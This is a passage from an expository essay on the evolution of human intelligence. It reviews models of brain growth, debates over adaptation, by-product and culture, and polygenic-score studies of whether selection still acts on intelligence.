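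Dunsworth also questioned whether human babies are born early at all. Our pregnancies are longer than expected for a primate of our size, and our newborns have the largest brains of any primate. They seem underdeveloped because their brains are only about 30% of adult size, compared with about 40% for chimpanzees and 50% for capuchin monkeys. By this measure, according to *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, humans are born seven months too early compared with other great apes. But this percentage can be low either because newborns' brains are small or because adults' brains are large. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* attributes the human figure mainly to growth after birth. If that is right, the loop is missing a step, because larger adult brains did not necessarily make newborns much more helpless.

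Piantadosi and Kidd's model requires a maximum size at birth, but that limit need not come from the width of the pelvis. Chimpanzee babies pass through the birth canal easily, yet they too are born with a small fraction of their adult brain size. Dunsworth's explanation is that a mother's metabolism cannot support a growing fetus beyond a certain point.

They also claim that their theory explains why such intelligence evolved in mammals, since a bird's skull can keep growing after the egg is laid. But birds that hatch helpless tend to have larger adult brains than birds that can soon look after themselves, and *The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task* reports a similar link between helplessness and test performance among warm-blooded animals. So helpless young and capable adults can evolve together without a limit on newborn head size. Food is a simpler explanation.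 A growing brain uses energy long before it can help the animal find food, and *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* emphasises that parents have to supply this energy. Parents that bring more food can raise larger-brained young, whether or not the young are hard to care for in other ways.

Owen Lovejoy, the anthropologist who edited Piantadosi and Kidd's paper, was more confident. In *Does a Newborn's Helplessness Hold the Key to Human Smarts?*, he told Scientific American that humans are so unusual that some kind of runaway selection "must" have been active. That does not follow, because an ordinary pressure that lasted for two million years could also have produced an unusual animal.

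### What do mathematical models predict?

Most of these accounts predict that brains grow, but not by how much. In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a model that predicts brain and body sizes in kilograms. Its simulated females divide their energy between growing a brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. Brain tissue requires as much energy as it does in real people, but it also stores skills that help the females obtain energy.

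The females use their skills in four kinds of challenge. They may face the environment alone (ecological) or with a partner (cooperative), compete against another individual, or join a partner in competing against another pair, which represents competition between groups. González-Forero and Gardner searched for the mix of challenges that would produce the brain and body sizes of real hominins. For *Homo sapiens*, the best fit was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups. For Neanderthals, it was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative.

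These figures are the proportions of challenges that the simulated females face, so they do not mean that cooperation caused 30% of our brain growth. In the model, cooperation makes brains smaller, because a female that can rely on her partner's skills saves energy by growing less brain of her own. Competition between individuals does produce the kind of arms race that Humphrey's argument suggests, but brains need so much energy that it does not lead to stable brains and bodies of human size.

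Difficult ecological challenges are not enough either, because human-sized brains evolve in the model only if skilled individuals continue to benefit substantially from learning more. González-Forero suggests that culture could make this possible by giving them more to learn, but the model does not include culture.

The model's good match with human brain size is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the mixture of challenges that produced it. The model also produces a long childhood and an adolescence, but the researchers had adjusted several other parameters to fit human growth.

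González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, used a newer version to follow evolution step by step. Brains grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, even though selection never acted directly on brain size. It acted directly only on the amount of tissue in ovarian follicles that are nearly ready to release an egg, which determines fertility in the model. The change in brain size at each step is proportional to

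Σ Lⱼsⱼ

where sⱼ is the strength of selection on follicles at age j, and Lⱼ is the genetic covariance between brain size and follicles at that age. A positive Lⱼ means that genes for larger brains go with more follicles at age j.

Suppose there were only two ages, with selection of strength 1 on early follicles and 0.6 on late ones. If larger brains go with fewer early follicles (L = −0.2) but more late ones (L = 0.5), the sum is (1 × −0.2) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.1, so larger brains evolve. González-Forero found this pattern in the model, where females evolved to start reproducing later but became more fertile as adults. When he set every L to zero, brain size did not evolve.

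The model has no direct selection on the brain because it assumes that a female's survival does not depend on her brain and that her fertility depends only on her follicles, so this absence is not a finding about real women. But the result does show that a brain of human size can evolve without direct selection on it. Mark Grabowski had concluded in 2016, from an analysis of only brain and body size, that selection on brain size drove the growth of both in hominins.

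González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe the brain in this model as a by-product of selection for fertility. The term fits poorly if a by-product is a trait that merely came along with another. Blood, for example, is red because haemoglobin is red, and the colour does nothing to help haemoglobin carry oxygen. In the model, however, a larger brain contributes indirectly to fertility by bringing more skills, which bring more energy for follicles.

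The model only partly matches the fossil record. At roughly 11,500 years per step, the path to *Homo sapiens* takes about the right time, but *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals reach their final brain sizes much too early. On the way to *Homo habilis*, brain size swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams, which González-Forero and Gómez-Robles consider unlikely. They recommend comparing many versions of the model with the data, now that each run takes a few minutes instead of several days.

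Even that would not test all the rival accounts. The simulated females reproduce without males, so cleverness cannot help them attract mates, and a child's survival does not depend on how clever her mother is. The model can compare ecological challenges with some social ones, but the fact that it works without sexual selection or clever parents is not evidence against either.

### Do brains and reproductive organs share genes?

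Khatib's review suggests that selection on reproduction could also affect the brain, and vice versa, if the same genes help to build brains and produce sperm or eggs. Khatib and colleagues identified 8,464 protein-coding genes that are active in both the brain and the testis or sperm, and most had similar patterns of activity in sheep, rats, mice, macaques and humans. Earlier research had found that patterns of gene activity in the brain and testis are more alike than in any other pair of tissues.

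Some genes are important to both the brain and reproduction. Disabling the mouse version of the Huntington's disease gene in the forebrain and testis causes nerve cells to degenerate and makes the animals sterile. In humans, changes in the gene *FMR1* can cause inherited intellectual disability and problems with the ovaries.

Khatib proposes that sexual selection acts on these shared networks, but the evidence does not show this. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so 8,464 is more than two fifths of them. Many genes are active in several tissues because most cells need them. A mutation that damages both brain and testis shows that both need the gene, but it does not show that improving one would improve the other. Khatib describes much of the evidence as indirect, and the review does not cover the growth of hominin brains.

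In González-Forero's model, brains and follicles evolve together because of a link that arises as the body develops and spends its energy, not because they share genes. He assumes that mutations affect the growth of each tissue separately. If many mutations in fact affect both, that would add another link, which could either help or hinder brain growth.

### Which accounts compete, and which combine?

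The ecological and social accounts are rival explanations of the same primate data, and at present diet predicts brain size better than group size does. The accounts also differ on cooperation. In Dunbar's account, an animal needs a larger brain to manage its partners, whereas in González-Forero and Gardner's model, having partners lets it get by with a smaller one. Both effects could be real, since hunting with a partner may require less skill at tracking but more skill at judging whether the partner will share the meat.

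Explanations based on food and infant care are much easier to combine. Hawkes (2023), in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, begins with ancestors who moved into places without foods that infants could handle. Chimpanzees feed themselves once weaned, but young hominins in such places would have depended on others for longer. Hawkes argues that longer lives, slower maturation and shorter gaps between births can explain both our larger brains and our cooperation, partly because mammals that develop for longer grow larger brains. On this view, difficult food could have provided the initial pressure that Piantadosi and Kidd's loop needs, and relatives who shared food could have provided the energy for the larger brains that followed.

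Sexual selection conflicts with the other accounts only if cleverness was useless outside courtship. If people preferred partners who were good at finding food or looking after children, mate choice would have strengthened selection for the same abilities. It would then be very hard to tell how much of the brain's growth was due to courtship, because the people best at feeding a family would also have had the most choice of partners.

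## Is human intelligence an adaptation, a by-product or a product of culture?

Our ancestors found food, managed rivals, attracted mates and raised infants. People can also prove theorems, read and play chess, which nobody did while the human brain was evolving to its present size. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought such abilities showed that natural selection alone could not have produced the human mind.

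### Why can people do mathematics?

In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), Wallace pointed out that selection makes an animal only slightly better than its competitors and cannot prepare an organ for future use. On a scale where the average ape brain volume was 10, he put that of the people he called savages at 26 and that of Europeans at 32. Yet he thought that even a ratio of a thousand to one would understate the difference in ability between a good mathematician and someone who could count only to three or five. He concluded that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for a forager, and that some higher power had provided the rest in advance.

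Wallace was right that selection has no foresight, but he was badly wrong to think that foragers needed little more thought than wolves or foxes. In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) quotes a description of Yanomamö men in the Amazon hunting an armadillo in its burrow. They recognised an active burrow by the insects at its entrance, fanned smoke into it and sealed the other exits where smoke came out. They dug several holes in the wrong place before one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it into the burrow and twirled it. The others heard the knot through the ground, dug there and found the armadillo.

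Such skills take a long time to learn. Pinker cites data showing that hunter-gatherer men do not produce as much food as they eat until age 18, and produce the most at 32. The American philosopher Chauncey Wright had given Wallace a different answer in 1870, in *Limits of Natural Selection*. He suggested that even a little skill with language might take more brain power than great skill at anything else, in which case foragers and philosophers would need brains of much the same size.

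These replies explain why foragers need large brains, but not why the same brains can do mathematics. Pinker argues that people reuse abilities that evolved for reasoning about objects, forces and each other. English uses the same verb for movement, possession and time, as when a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance goes to Fred and a meeting goes from 3:00 to 4:00. People also make the same kinds of inference across these subjects. If a goat moves to a field, it is there now and was not there before, and if Michael gives Lisa the goat, she owns it now and did not before. Children extend the parallel in ways they can't have copied from adults, as when one asked for "reading behind the dinner", meaning after it.

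This evidence shows that people connect space with time and ownership, but not that mathematics depends on the connection. Still, Wallace's puzzle is weaker than it first appears, because an ability to learn usually extends beyond the tasks that made it useful. Bumble bees, for example, have to learn to handle many kinds of flower, and Dornhaus notes that they can also learn to get food out of tunnels and mazes that scientists build.

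### Spandrels and the evidence for design

If Pinker is right, the hunter's reasoning is an adaptation and the mathematician's is a by-product of it. Stephen Jay Gould thought that by-products made up far more of the mind than that. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, began with the architecture of St Mark's in Venice. Any dome resting on rounded arches leaves tapering triangular spaces between neighbouring arches, which they called spandrels. The mosaics in St Mark's fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architects made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of a similar mistake when they divide an animal into separate traits, invent a use for each, and invent another when the first turns out to be wrong.

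In 1991 Gould applied the argument to the human brain. He wrote that selection may have enlarged the brain for some purpose, but that most of what it does now, including reading and writing, is a side effect of its size and complexity. His view differs from González-Forero's 2024 model, in which selection acts directly only on fertility but larger brains still contribute to fertility.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in 1995 that the architects of St Mark's could have filled the corners in other ways, and may have chosen this one because it suited mosaics. His reply shows that "by-product", like "adaptation", is a historical claim that needs evidence. There is also no reason for a by-product to be well organised for a task. The redness of blood, a by-product, has none of the complex organisation of an eye, whose many parts all help to form an image.

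George Williams proposed in 1966 that biologists should call a trait an adaptation only if it shows this kind of special design. Schmitt and Pilcher (2004) later tried to make the standard more explicit in *Evaluating Evidence of Psychological Adaptation*, which lists eight kinds of evidence: theory, psychology, medicine, physiology, genetics, other species, hunter-gatherers and comparisons between cultures. They call the evidence minimal if it is of one kind, moderate if it covers two or three, extensive if it covers four or five, and exemplary if it covers six or more. Researchers must also judge the quality of the studies within each kind.

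Evidence from psychology, physiology, medicine, genetics and more than one culture can make an ability look like an adaptation when it is not. Reading cannot be an adaptation, because people invented writing only about 5,000 years ago and until recently most people could not read. Yet skilled readers recognise words quickly and without effort, and a small area on the left side of the brain responds strongly to written words, in roughly the same place in readers of English and Chinese. Injury to this area can destroy the ability to read while sparing speech, and twin studies show that genes affect how easily children learn to read.

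Schmitt and Pilcher expect adaptations to be universal, so they could exclude reading as an adaptation only because they knew that many societies have done without it. Schaller (2002), in *The Evidentiary Standard of Special Design is a Little Bit Like Heaven*, defends the search for special design even where nobody can convincingly demonstrate it, because the search can produce discoveries about how minds work now. This is a good reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence of where a mental ability came from.

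### Can anyone match present minds to ancestral ones?

The philosopher Subrena Smith thinks that evolutionary psychologists cannot find out. As she describes their field, they explain how people think now by what the same mechanisms did for ancestors in the Pleistocene, the period that ended about 11,700 years ago. In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019), she argues that they would need to show three things:

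1. The mechanism people have today corresponds to one that selection favoured in their ancestors.
2. Today's mechanism descends from the ancestral one.
3. It has kept the same function.

Smith calls this the matching problem. Minds leave no fossils, and learning can produce a mechanism as specialised as reading, so she concludes that evolutionary psychology in its present form is impossible.

A reply in ProSocial World's *Is evolutionary psychology impossible* accepts the three conditions but points out that Smith thinks researchers have met them in one case, the eye-blink reflex. She considers it highly plausible that this reflex is an adaptation. Nobody has observed it in Pleistocene humans, but it protects the eye, works automatically and occurs in all groups of mammals and in birds. Researchers can make similar comparisons for spatial memory or the attachment between mothers and infants,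 which people share with other primates.

The eye-blink example shows that "impossible" is too strong, but it helps much less with abilities that only humans have, the ones that puzzled Wallace. The ProSocial World reply concedes this about language and relies instead on inference to the best explanation, in which scientists prefer the hypothesis that best predicts new observations, without directly confirming every step. Biologists study human menopause this way. The method is respectable, but it can go wrong when two hypotheses predict the same things. The reply describes a hypothetical world in which everyone can read and nobody remembers a time when people could not. Psychologists there might well mistake reading for an adaptation.

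The biologist Jerry Coyne also thought Smith was asking too much. In *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), published on Why Evolution Is True, he recommended comparing humans with other primates and testing predictions, such as whether less promiscuous men have fewer children. But counting children measures current selection. If literate people had more children than others, that would not explain how people became able to read.

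### Did selection build a mechanism for catching cheats?

In *Adapting Minds* (2005), David Buller, another philosopher, examined particular findings, including claims about jealousy, mate preferences and violence by step-parents. The case most relevant to intelligence concerns a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s.

In one reasoning test, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get this right. In another version, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards stand for four customers: one drinking beer, one drinking cola,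 one aged 25 and one aged 16. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

In 1989 Leda Cosmides reported that people also do well with unfamiliar rules of this sort, such as an invented custom that only men with a tattoo may eat cassava root. She and John Tooby concluded that selection had produced a mechanism for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Cooperation between unrelated people is hard to sustain if cheats go unnoticed.

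Buller, following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, replied that the puzzles also differ because people must find out whether the rule about letters and numbers is true, while the bar's rule applies whether or not anybody obeys it, and people only have to find who is breaking it. Looking for offenders may be easier, whatever the offence.

If so, people should do just as well with rules that have nothing to do with cheating. They do well with safety rules, such as one requiring anyone who clears up blood to wear gloves. Cosmides and Tooby explained this by proposing another mechanism, for avoiding hazards. Adding a mechanism in this way looks like the habit Gould and Lewontin complained about.

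But evidence from a patient known as R.M., who had damage to brain areas important in social life, later supported the distinction. In 2002 Valerie Stone, Cosmides, Tooby and colleagues reported that he solved 70% of puzzles about safety rules but only 39% of those about cheating, while people without brain damage did about equally well on both. Buller's explanation cannot account for R.M.'s scores, because both kinds of puzzle involve finding who is breaking a rule.

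R.M. is only one patient, and his injury is weak evidence of where the mechanism came from. Brain damage can also destroy reading while sparing speech, even though reading is a cultural invention. Adults' reasoning about cheats may be partly separate from their other reasoning because selection favoured genes for this, or because they spent their childhoods arguing about who had taken more than their share.

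### What does culture explain?

The Yanomamö hunters learned smoke-hunting from earlier generations. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people survive mainly through knowledge passed down in this way, and that individual reasoning contributes much less than Pinker thinks. He gives the example of Robert Burke and William Wills, explorers who ran short of food in the Australian desert in 1861. The Yandruwandha people who lived there ate nardoo, a fern, after preparing it in ways that reduce an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills gathered and pounded nardoo but didn't follow the full method. They grew weaker although they ate plenty of it, and died. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha looked after him.

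Henrich calls the process behind such methods cumulative culture. Each generation learns from the last and adds improvements, until people can do things that none of them could have invented alone. If each generation passes on a fraction f of its knowledge and adds 10 new units, the total will settle at 10/(1 − f) units. That is 20 units if people pass on half of what they know, 50 at 80%, and 200 at 95%. A brain with room for 60 units would be large enough with 80% copying but far too small with 95%, so better copying can make larger brains worth having.

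In 2018 Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues built a much fuller model of this idea. Its simulated individuals inherit genes that affect their brain size and how much they learn from others. Larger brains can store more knowledge but increase the risk of death, while knowledge reduces that risk. In most runs, brain size levels off. Brain size and knowledge keep driving each other upwards only under narrow conditions, which include accurate copying, individuals inventive enough to produce knowledge worth copying, and surroundings in which knowledge greatly improves survival. This would help explain why human intelligence is so rare. But brains in the model only acquire and store knowledge, so the model cannot show that doing so caused real brains to grow.

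A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues supports the emphasis on learning from others. Children aged two and a half were no better than chimpanzees at problems about space, quantity and causes. On social tasks, which included copying a demonstrated solution, the children got about three quarters right and the chimpanzees about a third. The demonstrators were human, which gave the children an advantage.

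In Henrich's account, culture rather than genes explains particular techniques, but selection on genes still explains the brain that learns them. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that people became so good at learning together because selection favoured those who transmitted culture efficiently. This explanation is still gene-centred, but it adds a new source of selection pressure, because what people learned from each other changed which genes were useful.

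The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives genes a smaller role. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that children learn some ways of thinking from other people, much as they learn to read. Her examples include imitation, language and mindreading (working out what others believe and want). On her account, genes supply a friendlier temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and self-control. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* similarly starts with minds much like a chimpanzee's and adds only small inherited changes, such as more social tolerance and better working memory.

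The evidence on imitation has shifted in Heyes's favour. Many psychologists believed that newborn babies copy facial gestures, which would be hard to explain by learning. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies at four ages between one and nine weeks. The babies were no more likely to stick out their tongues after seeing an adult do it than after seeing other gestures. Andrew Meltzoff, who reported newborn imitation in the 1970s, disputes the result.

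From the late 1970s, deaf children who came together in new schools in Nicaragua created a sign language, which at first had few signs for thinking or knowing. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that, as adults, the first signers were worse than younger ones at predicting what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Two years later, after learning more signs for mental states, the first signers did much better. This is good evidence that mindreading depends on other people, although the new signs might have helped them to use an ability they already had. But the same language is a problem for Heyes. The children developed its grammar without adults who could teach it to them, so language does not seem to be a gadget in the way that reading is.

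### How could researchers tell the three answers apart?

Each answer makes different predictions about a mental ability.

| | Adaptation | By-product | Product of culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children without teaching or models | Develop it | Develop it if they have the ability it comes from | Do not develop it |
| Genes that affect it | Some have specific effects on it and show signs of selection | Same genes as the ability it comes from | Mainly affect learning in general |
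| When it appeared | While the problem it solves affected reproduction | With the ability it comes from | After somebody invented it, spreading through contact |

Mathematics, Wallace's own example, illustrates the first test. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues described the Munduruku of the Amazon, whose language has no words for exact numbers above five. The Munduruku compared large sets of dots about as well as French people did, but were much worse at exact subtraction when the numbers were larger than four or five. Many animals can also compare quantities roughly. So rough estimation develops without schooling, while exact arithmetic with large numbers depends on culture. The capacity to learn exact arithmetic still needs an explanation, and Pinker's by-product account is more plausible than direct selection for mathematics.

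Genetic tests have been less decisive. Pinker predicted in 2010 that genes with particularly large effects on intelligence, language or social life would show signs of past selection. One of his examples was *FOXP2*, a gene in which mutations disrupt speech. But in 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues found no evidence of recent selection on the gene in a more diverse sample of people. Other researchers have found rapid evolution in nearby DNA that regulates it, which ProSocial World calls "suggestive at best", because selection might have favoured those changes for their effects elsewhere in the body. Showing that a trait is heritable doesn't show that it is an adaptation either, since differences in reading ability among schoolchildren are heritable even though reading is an invention.

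If cumulative culture drove the growth of the brain, complicated techniques should appear in the archaeological record before or during that growth. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make stone tools from the last 3.3 million years. Tools became too complicated to plausibly make without cumulative culture only about 600,000 years ago, when some hominins already had brains of about 1,000 cubic centimetres. This counts against culture as the cause of the earlier growth but does not rule it out, because knowledge of plants would not show up in stone tools and wooden tools usually rot. Finds of much older wooden tools that took many steps to make would strengthen Henrich's case.

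## Does natural selection still act on human intelligence?

If culture changed which genes were useful, it might also have ended selection on intelligence. James Miles, who writes about evolutionary theory, made this case in "We're as Smart as the Universe Gets" (*Philosophy Now*, 2024), arguing that human intelligence is already as high as evolution can take any species.

### Why would intelligence stop evolving?

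Miles's argument has three steps:

1. Cleverer animals are better at cheating one another, and cheating breaks up groups that depend on cooperation. The need for stable groups therefore keeps animal intelligence below a low ceiling.
2. Language took one species past this ceiling. Miles follows the biologist John Maynard Smith, whose 1995 book with Eörs Szathmáry treated language as one of the major transitions in the history of life, like the origin of sexual reproduction.
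3. People with language could form enormous groups based on culture instead of kinship. Natural selection then had nothing left to act on, so intelligence stopped at a second ceiling. Intelligent aliens would stop there too, with an average IQ of about 100.

His evidence that cheating limits intelligence comes from group sizes. Wildebeest, which don't need to cooperate to eat grass, move in herds of tens of thousands. Baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzee groups rarely exceed a hundred. A few examples are weak evidence of a trend, and neither Dunbar's comparison of primates nor DeCasien's supports it. Cheating could also raise intelligence, through the kind of arms race Humphrey described.

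Miles says the low ceiling applies everywhere in nature. But in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023) found that wild mouse lemurs with better cognitive scores lived longer. If the differences are heritable, selection may still favour better cognition in that species. Mouse lemurs may be an exception because they forage alone, but any exception would contradict Miles's claim that the ceiling is universal.

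He has a stronger case about language, since no other living species has anything like it. Its uniqueness does not show that human intelligence appeared suddenly, because hominin brains grew over millions of years, and the gap between people and chimpanzees looks so wide partly because all the species in between are extinct.

Culture did not necessarily end selection. People in a nation of millions still meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for it. Culture can also create new selection. For example, after people began to keep dairy animals, alleles that let adults digest milk became common in several populations. If selection on intelligence had stopped, harmful mutations would accumulate and intelligence would probably decline.

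Test designers set the average IQ score at 100 however well the people they test perform, so 100 is not a natural limit.

### What is a polygenic score?

Researchers can check whether selection has stopped by comparing people's genes with the number of children they have. No common allele has much effect by itself on intelligence or on how long people stay in school. Geneticists therefore examine hundreds of thousands of places in the genome where people differ. At each place, they estimate how much more schooling people have, on average, for each copy of a particular allele. A polygenic score adds up these estimates for one person:

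score = Σ βⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is the number of copies the person has of the allele at place j (0, 1 or 2), and βⱼ is the estimate for that allele. Suppose three alleles have estimates of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.03 years of schooling. Someone with two copies of the first and one copy of each of the others scores (2 × 0.02) + 0.01 − 0.03 = 0.02.

In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated genetic scores for Icelanders from about 620,000 places in the genome, using estimates from 278,948 people in other studies. The score explained 3.74% of the variation in Icelanders' schooling, a correlation of only 0.19, whereas the best single variant explained 0.10%. The score is nearly useless for predicting one person's schooling, but it can reveal small trends among 100,000 people.

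Some of this correlation comes from family environment. Parents with alleles linked to longer schooling pass on half of them, and they may also read to their children more or live near better schools. In 2018 Augustine Kong and other researchers in Iceland measured this effect using the alleles that parents had not passed on. Those alleles can't act in the child's body, yet a score based on them predicted the child's schooling about 30% as strongly as a score based on the inherited alleles. These scores also include alleles that lengthen schooling through traits other than intelligence, such as patience or good health.

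Polygenic scores are even less suitable for comparing populations. If people in one region stay in school longer because the region is rich, any allele common there can appear to increase schooling. Most of the alleles that geneticists measure are also just markers that lie near the ones that affect the trait, and a marker that predicts the trait in one population may not predict it in another.

Researchers have made this mistake even with height, which is much easier to measure than intelligence. Several studies concluded that selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. But *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) found much weaker evidence using estimates from a large British study whose participants had more similar ancestry. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* attributes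 the difference in height to ancestry from the herders of the Eurasian steppe, not to selection.

In *The Bell Curve Revisited*, Dalton Conley and Benjamin Domingue declined to use polygenic scores to compare groups with ancestry from different continents, because the comparison would be biased. A difference in average score between two populations is therefore not evidence that they differ in inherited ability.

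### Do people with higher scores have fewer children?

In Iceland, people with higher polygenic scores for educational attainment had fewer children. Kong's team studied 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975 and found that each additional standard deviation in the score was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. On average, women had 2.84 children and men had 2.73.

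The difference was mainly due to timing. Women had their first child 0.59 years later for each standard deviation increase in the score. If we ignore children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, women's scores are not correlated with their number of children.

The covariance in the Price equation gives the change per generation from these figures, which is −0.084/2.84 = −0.030 for mothers and −0.054/2.73 = −0.020 for fathers. Children get half their alleles from each parent, so the average score should fall by half the total, or 0.025 standard deviations. People with high scores also have children later. Allowing for this, Kong and colleagues estimated a fall of about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or 0.03 per generation of 29 years. The actual scores of Icelanders born since 1940 fell by about 0.012 per decade, close to the prediction.

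In a smaller sample of Icelanders who had taken an intelligence test, each additional standard deviation in the genetic score was associated with 3.8 more IQ points. The table uses this figure to compare the genetic trend with the Flynn effect, the rise in test scores in many countries during the twentieth century.

| | IQ points per decade | IQ points per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the measured score | −0.038 | −0.11 |
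| Fall extrapolated to all relevant genes | −0.30 | −0.9 |
| Flynn effect, 1932–1978 | +3.0 | +8.7 |

The extrapolation assumes that genes account for 30% of the variation in schooling, and that the alleles the score misses affect IQ and fertility in the same way as those it includes. The resulting estimate will be too large if the 3.8 points partly reflect family environment. Even if the estimate is correct, the Flynn effect was ten times as large and in the opposite direction.

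The Flynn effect has since ended or reversed in some countries, but this is not evidence of genetic decline. In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported that Norwegian men's scores had risen and then fallen, and that the same pattern appeared between older and younger brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which families had the most children cannot explain the difference between them.

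British data also show selection against alleles linked to education. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) compared 33 polygenic scores with numbers of children in UK Biobank, a health study of volunteers. Scores that predicted more education and higher earnings also predicted fewer children. This link was strongest among people with low incomes or little education and reversed among older parents.

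Their explanation is that a higher wage makes children easier to afford but also means that a parent loses more income for each hour spent on childcare. A parent who gives up 1,000 hours of work loses £10,000 at £10 an hour and £40,000 at £40 an hour, although the better-paid parent can more easily bear the loss. In their model, lost wages have the larger effect at low incomes, while at higher incomes the two effects roughly balance.

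This theory fits the differences between groups, but it may not be the whole explanation. For a typical score, educational attainment accounted for about a quarter of the link with fertility. The size of the link is also uncertain, because volunteers are not typical of the public. When Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui weighted the participants to resemble the British population, the estimated effects grew by 48% on average.

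### Why do men's test scores point the other way?

In Sweden, men who did better on intelligence tests had more children. Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, linked 779,146 men's military service tests to official records of their children. The data included nearly all the men a survey would have missed.

Men in the lowest of nine scoring groups had an average of 1.41 children, while those in the groups above the median had 1.87 to 1.89. The difference arose mainly because many of the lowest-scoring men had no children. It was larger when Kolk and Barclay compared brothers, so family poverty does not explain it.

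Among men who became fathers, the lowest-scoring group had their first child at age 27.6 on average and the highest-scoring group at 31. Counting children before the men were 30 would therefore have shown the opposite relationship, with the lowest groups having about twice as many children as the highest.

The pattern also appears in Norway. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, found that Norwegian men with high scores had children later but ended up with more. This remained true for men born from 1950 to 1981, although people in general were having fewer children and having them later.

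Neither study included women, and selection may act differently on them. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education ran in opposite directions in the two sexes, and cites similar results from the Nordic countries and the United States. Data on men alone therefore can't show how a whole population is changing.

The Swedish figures imply about 0.072 more children for each additional standard deviation in test score, which is 4% of the average of 1.80. If half the variation in test scores is genetic and women's scores have no link with fertility, the next generation's average would rise by 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01 standard deviations, or 0.15 IQ points. This is about as small as the fall in Iceland's measured score.

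But this calculation assumes that the genetic part of a man's test score has the same relationship with fertility as the rest of the score. A man whose score is low because of an injury at birth may be less likely to become a father, but this does not change which alleles the next generation inherits. The Icelandic data show that the two relationships can differ. When Kong's team analysed schooling and the polygenic score together, each extra year of schooling was associated with 0.011 more children for men, and each standard deviation increase in the polygenic score with 0.061 fewer.

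The Swedish and Icelandic results can both be right. Evolution depends on the genetic link, as in Dawkins's example of fast runners, and the Swedish study did not measure that link.

### What does ancient DNA add?

Ancient DNA lets researchers see how common an allele was thousands of years ago. But an allele's frequency can also change without selection, when one population replaces or mixes with another. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) therefore accounted for how closely all the individuals were related, then tested whether the date when someone lived still helped to predict which alleles they carried.

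One study covered 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, along with 6,438 modern ones. Over ten thousand years, the average polygenic score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 of a modern standard deviation. The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. Most of the selection happened more than about 2,000 years ago.

Correcting for ancestry removed a very strong trend in the polygenic score for height, but the trend for schooling remained. The schooling trend also appeared with estimates from East Asian studies, which should be free of errors caused by European ancestry. Within-family estimates, which largely remove the effects of family environment, gave weaker support.

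It is much less clear what selection was favouring. For most of this period nobody went to school or took an intelligence test. Many of the alleles linked to schooling and test scores are also linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on how people's bodies used food. Akbari and colleagues found no trend in alleles linked to brain volume.

These results also do not show that Europeans evolved further than anyone else. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) point out in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* that most such research has been limited to Europe, and they have begun to test other regions. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* notes that researchers know little about directional selection in African and Asian populations.

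The ancient rise was also slow, at 0.63 standard deviations over ten thousand years, or about 0.002 per generation. Iceland's score for schooling fell about 16 times as fast, and at that rate the whole ancient increase would disappear in roughly 630 years. This comparison is only approximate because the two studies used different scores.

### Has selection stopped or changed direction?

Selection on these alleles has not stopped. People had language and culture long before the period that Akbari's team studied, yet alleles linked to test scores still became more common during it. Selection also acted on such alleles in Iceland and Britain during the twentieth century. Both are large societies by Miles's standard, which counts against a reply he could make, that his second ceiling arrived only with large states, although that reply would roughly fit the slowdown about 2,000 years ago.

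However, the direction of selection has changed and may change again, because it depends on circumstances such as how long education takes, when people start families and whether men with few advantages can find partners. Kong's team attribute the decline in Iceland to an interaction between genes and a particular social environment, and say it could be temporary.

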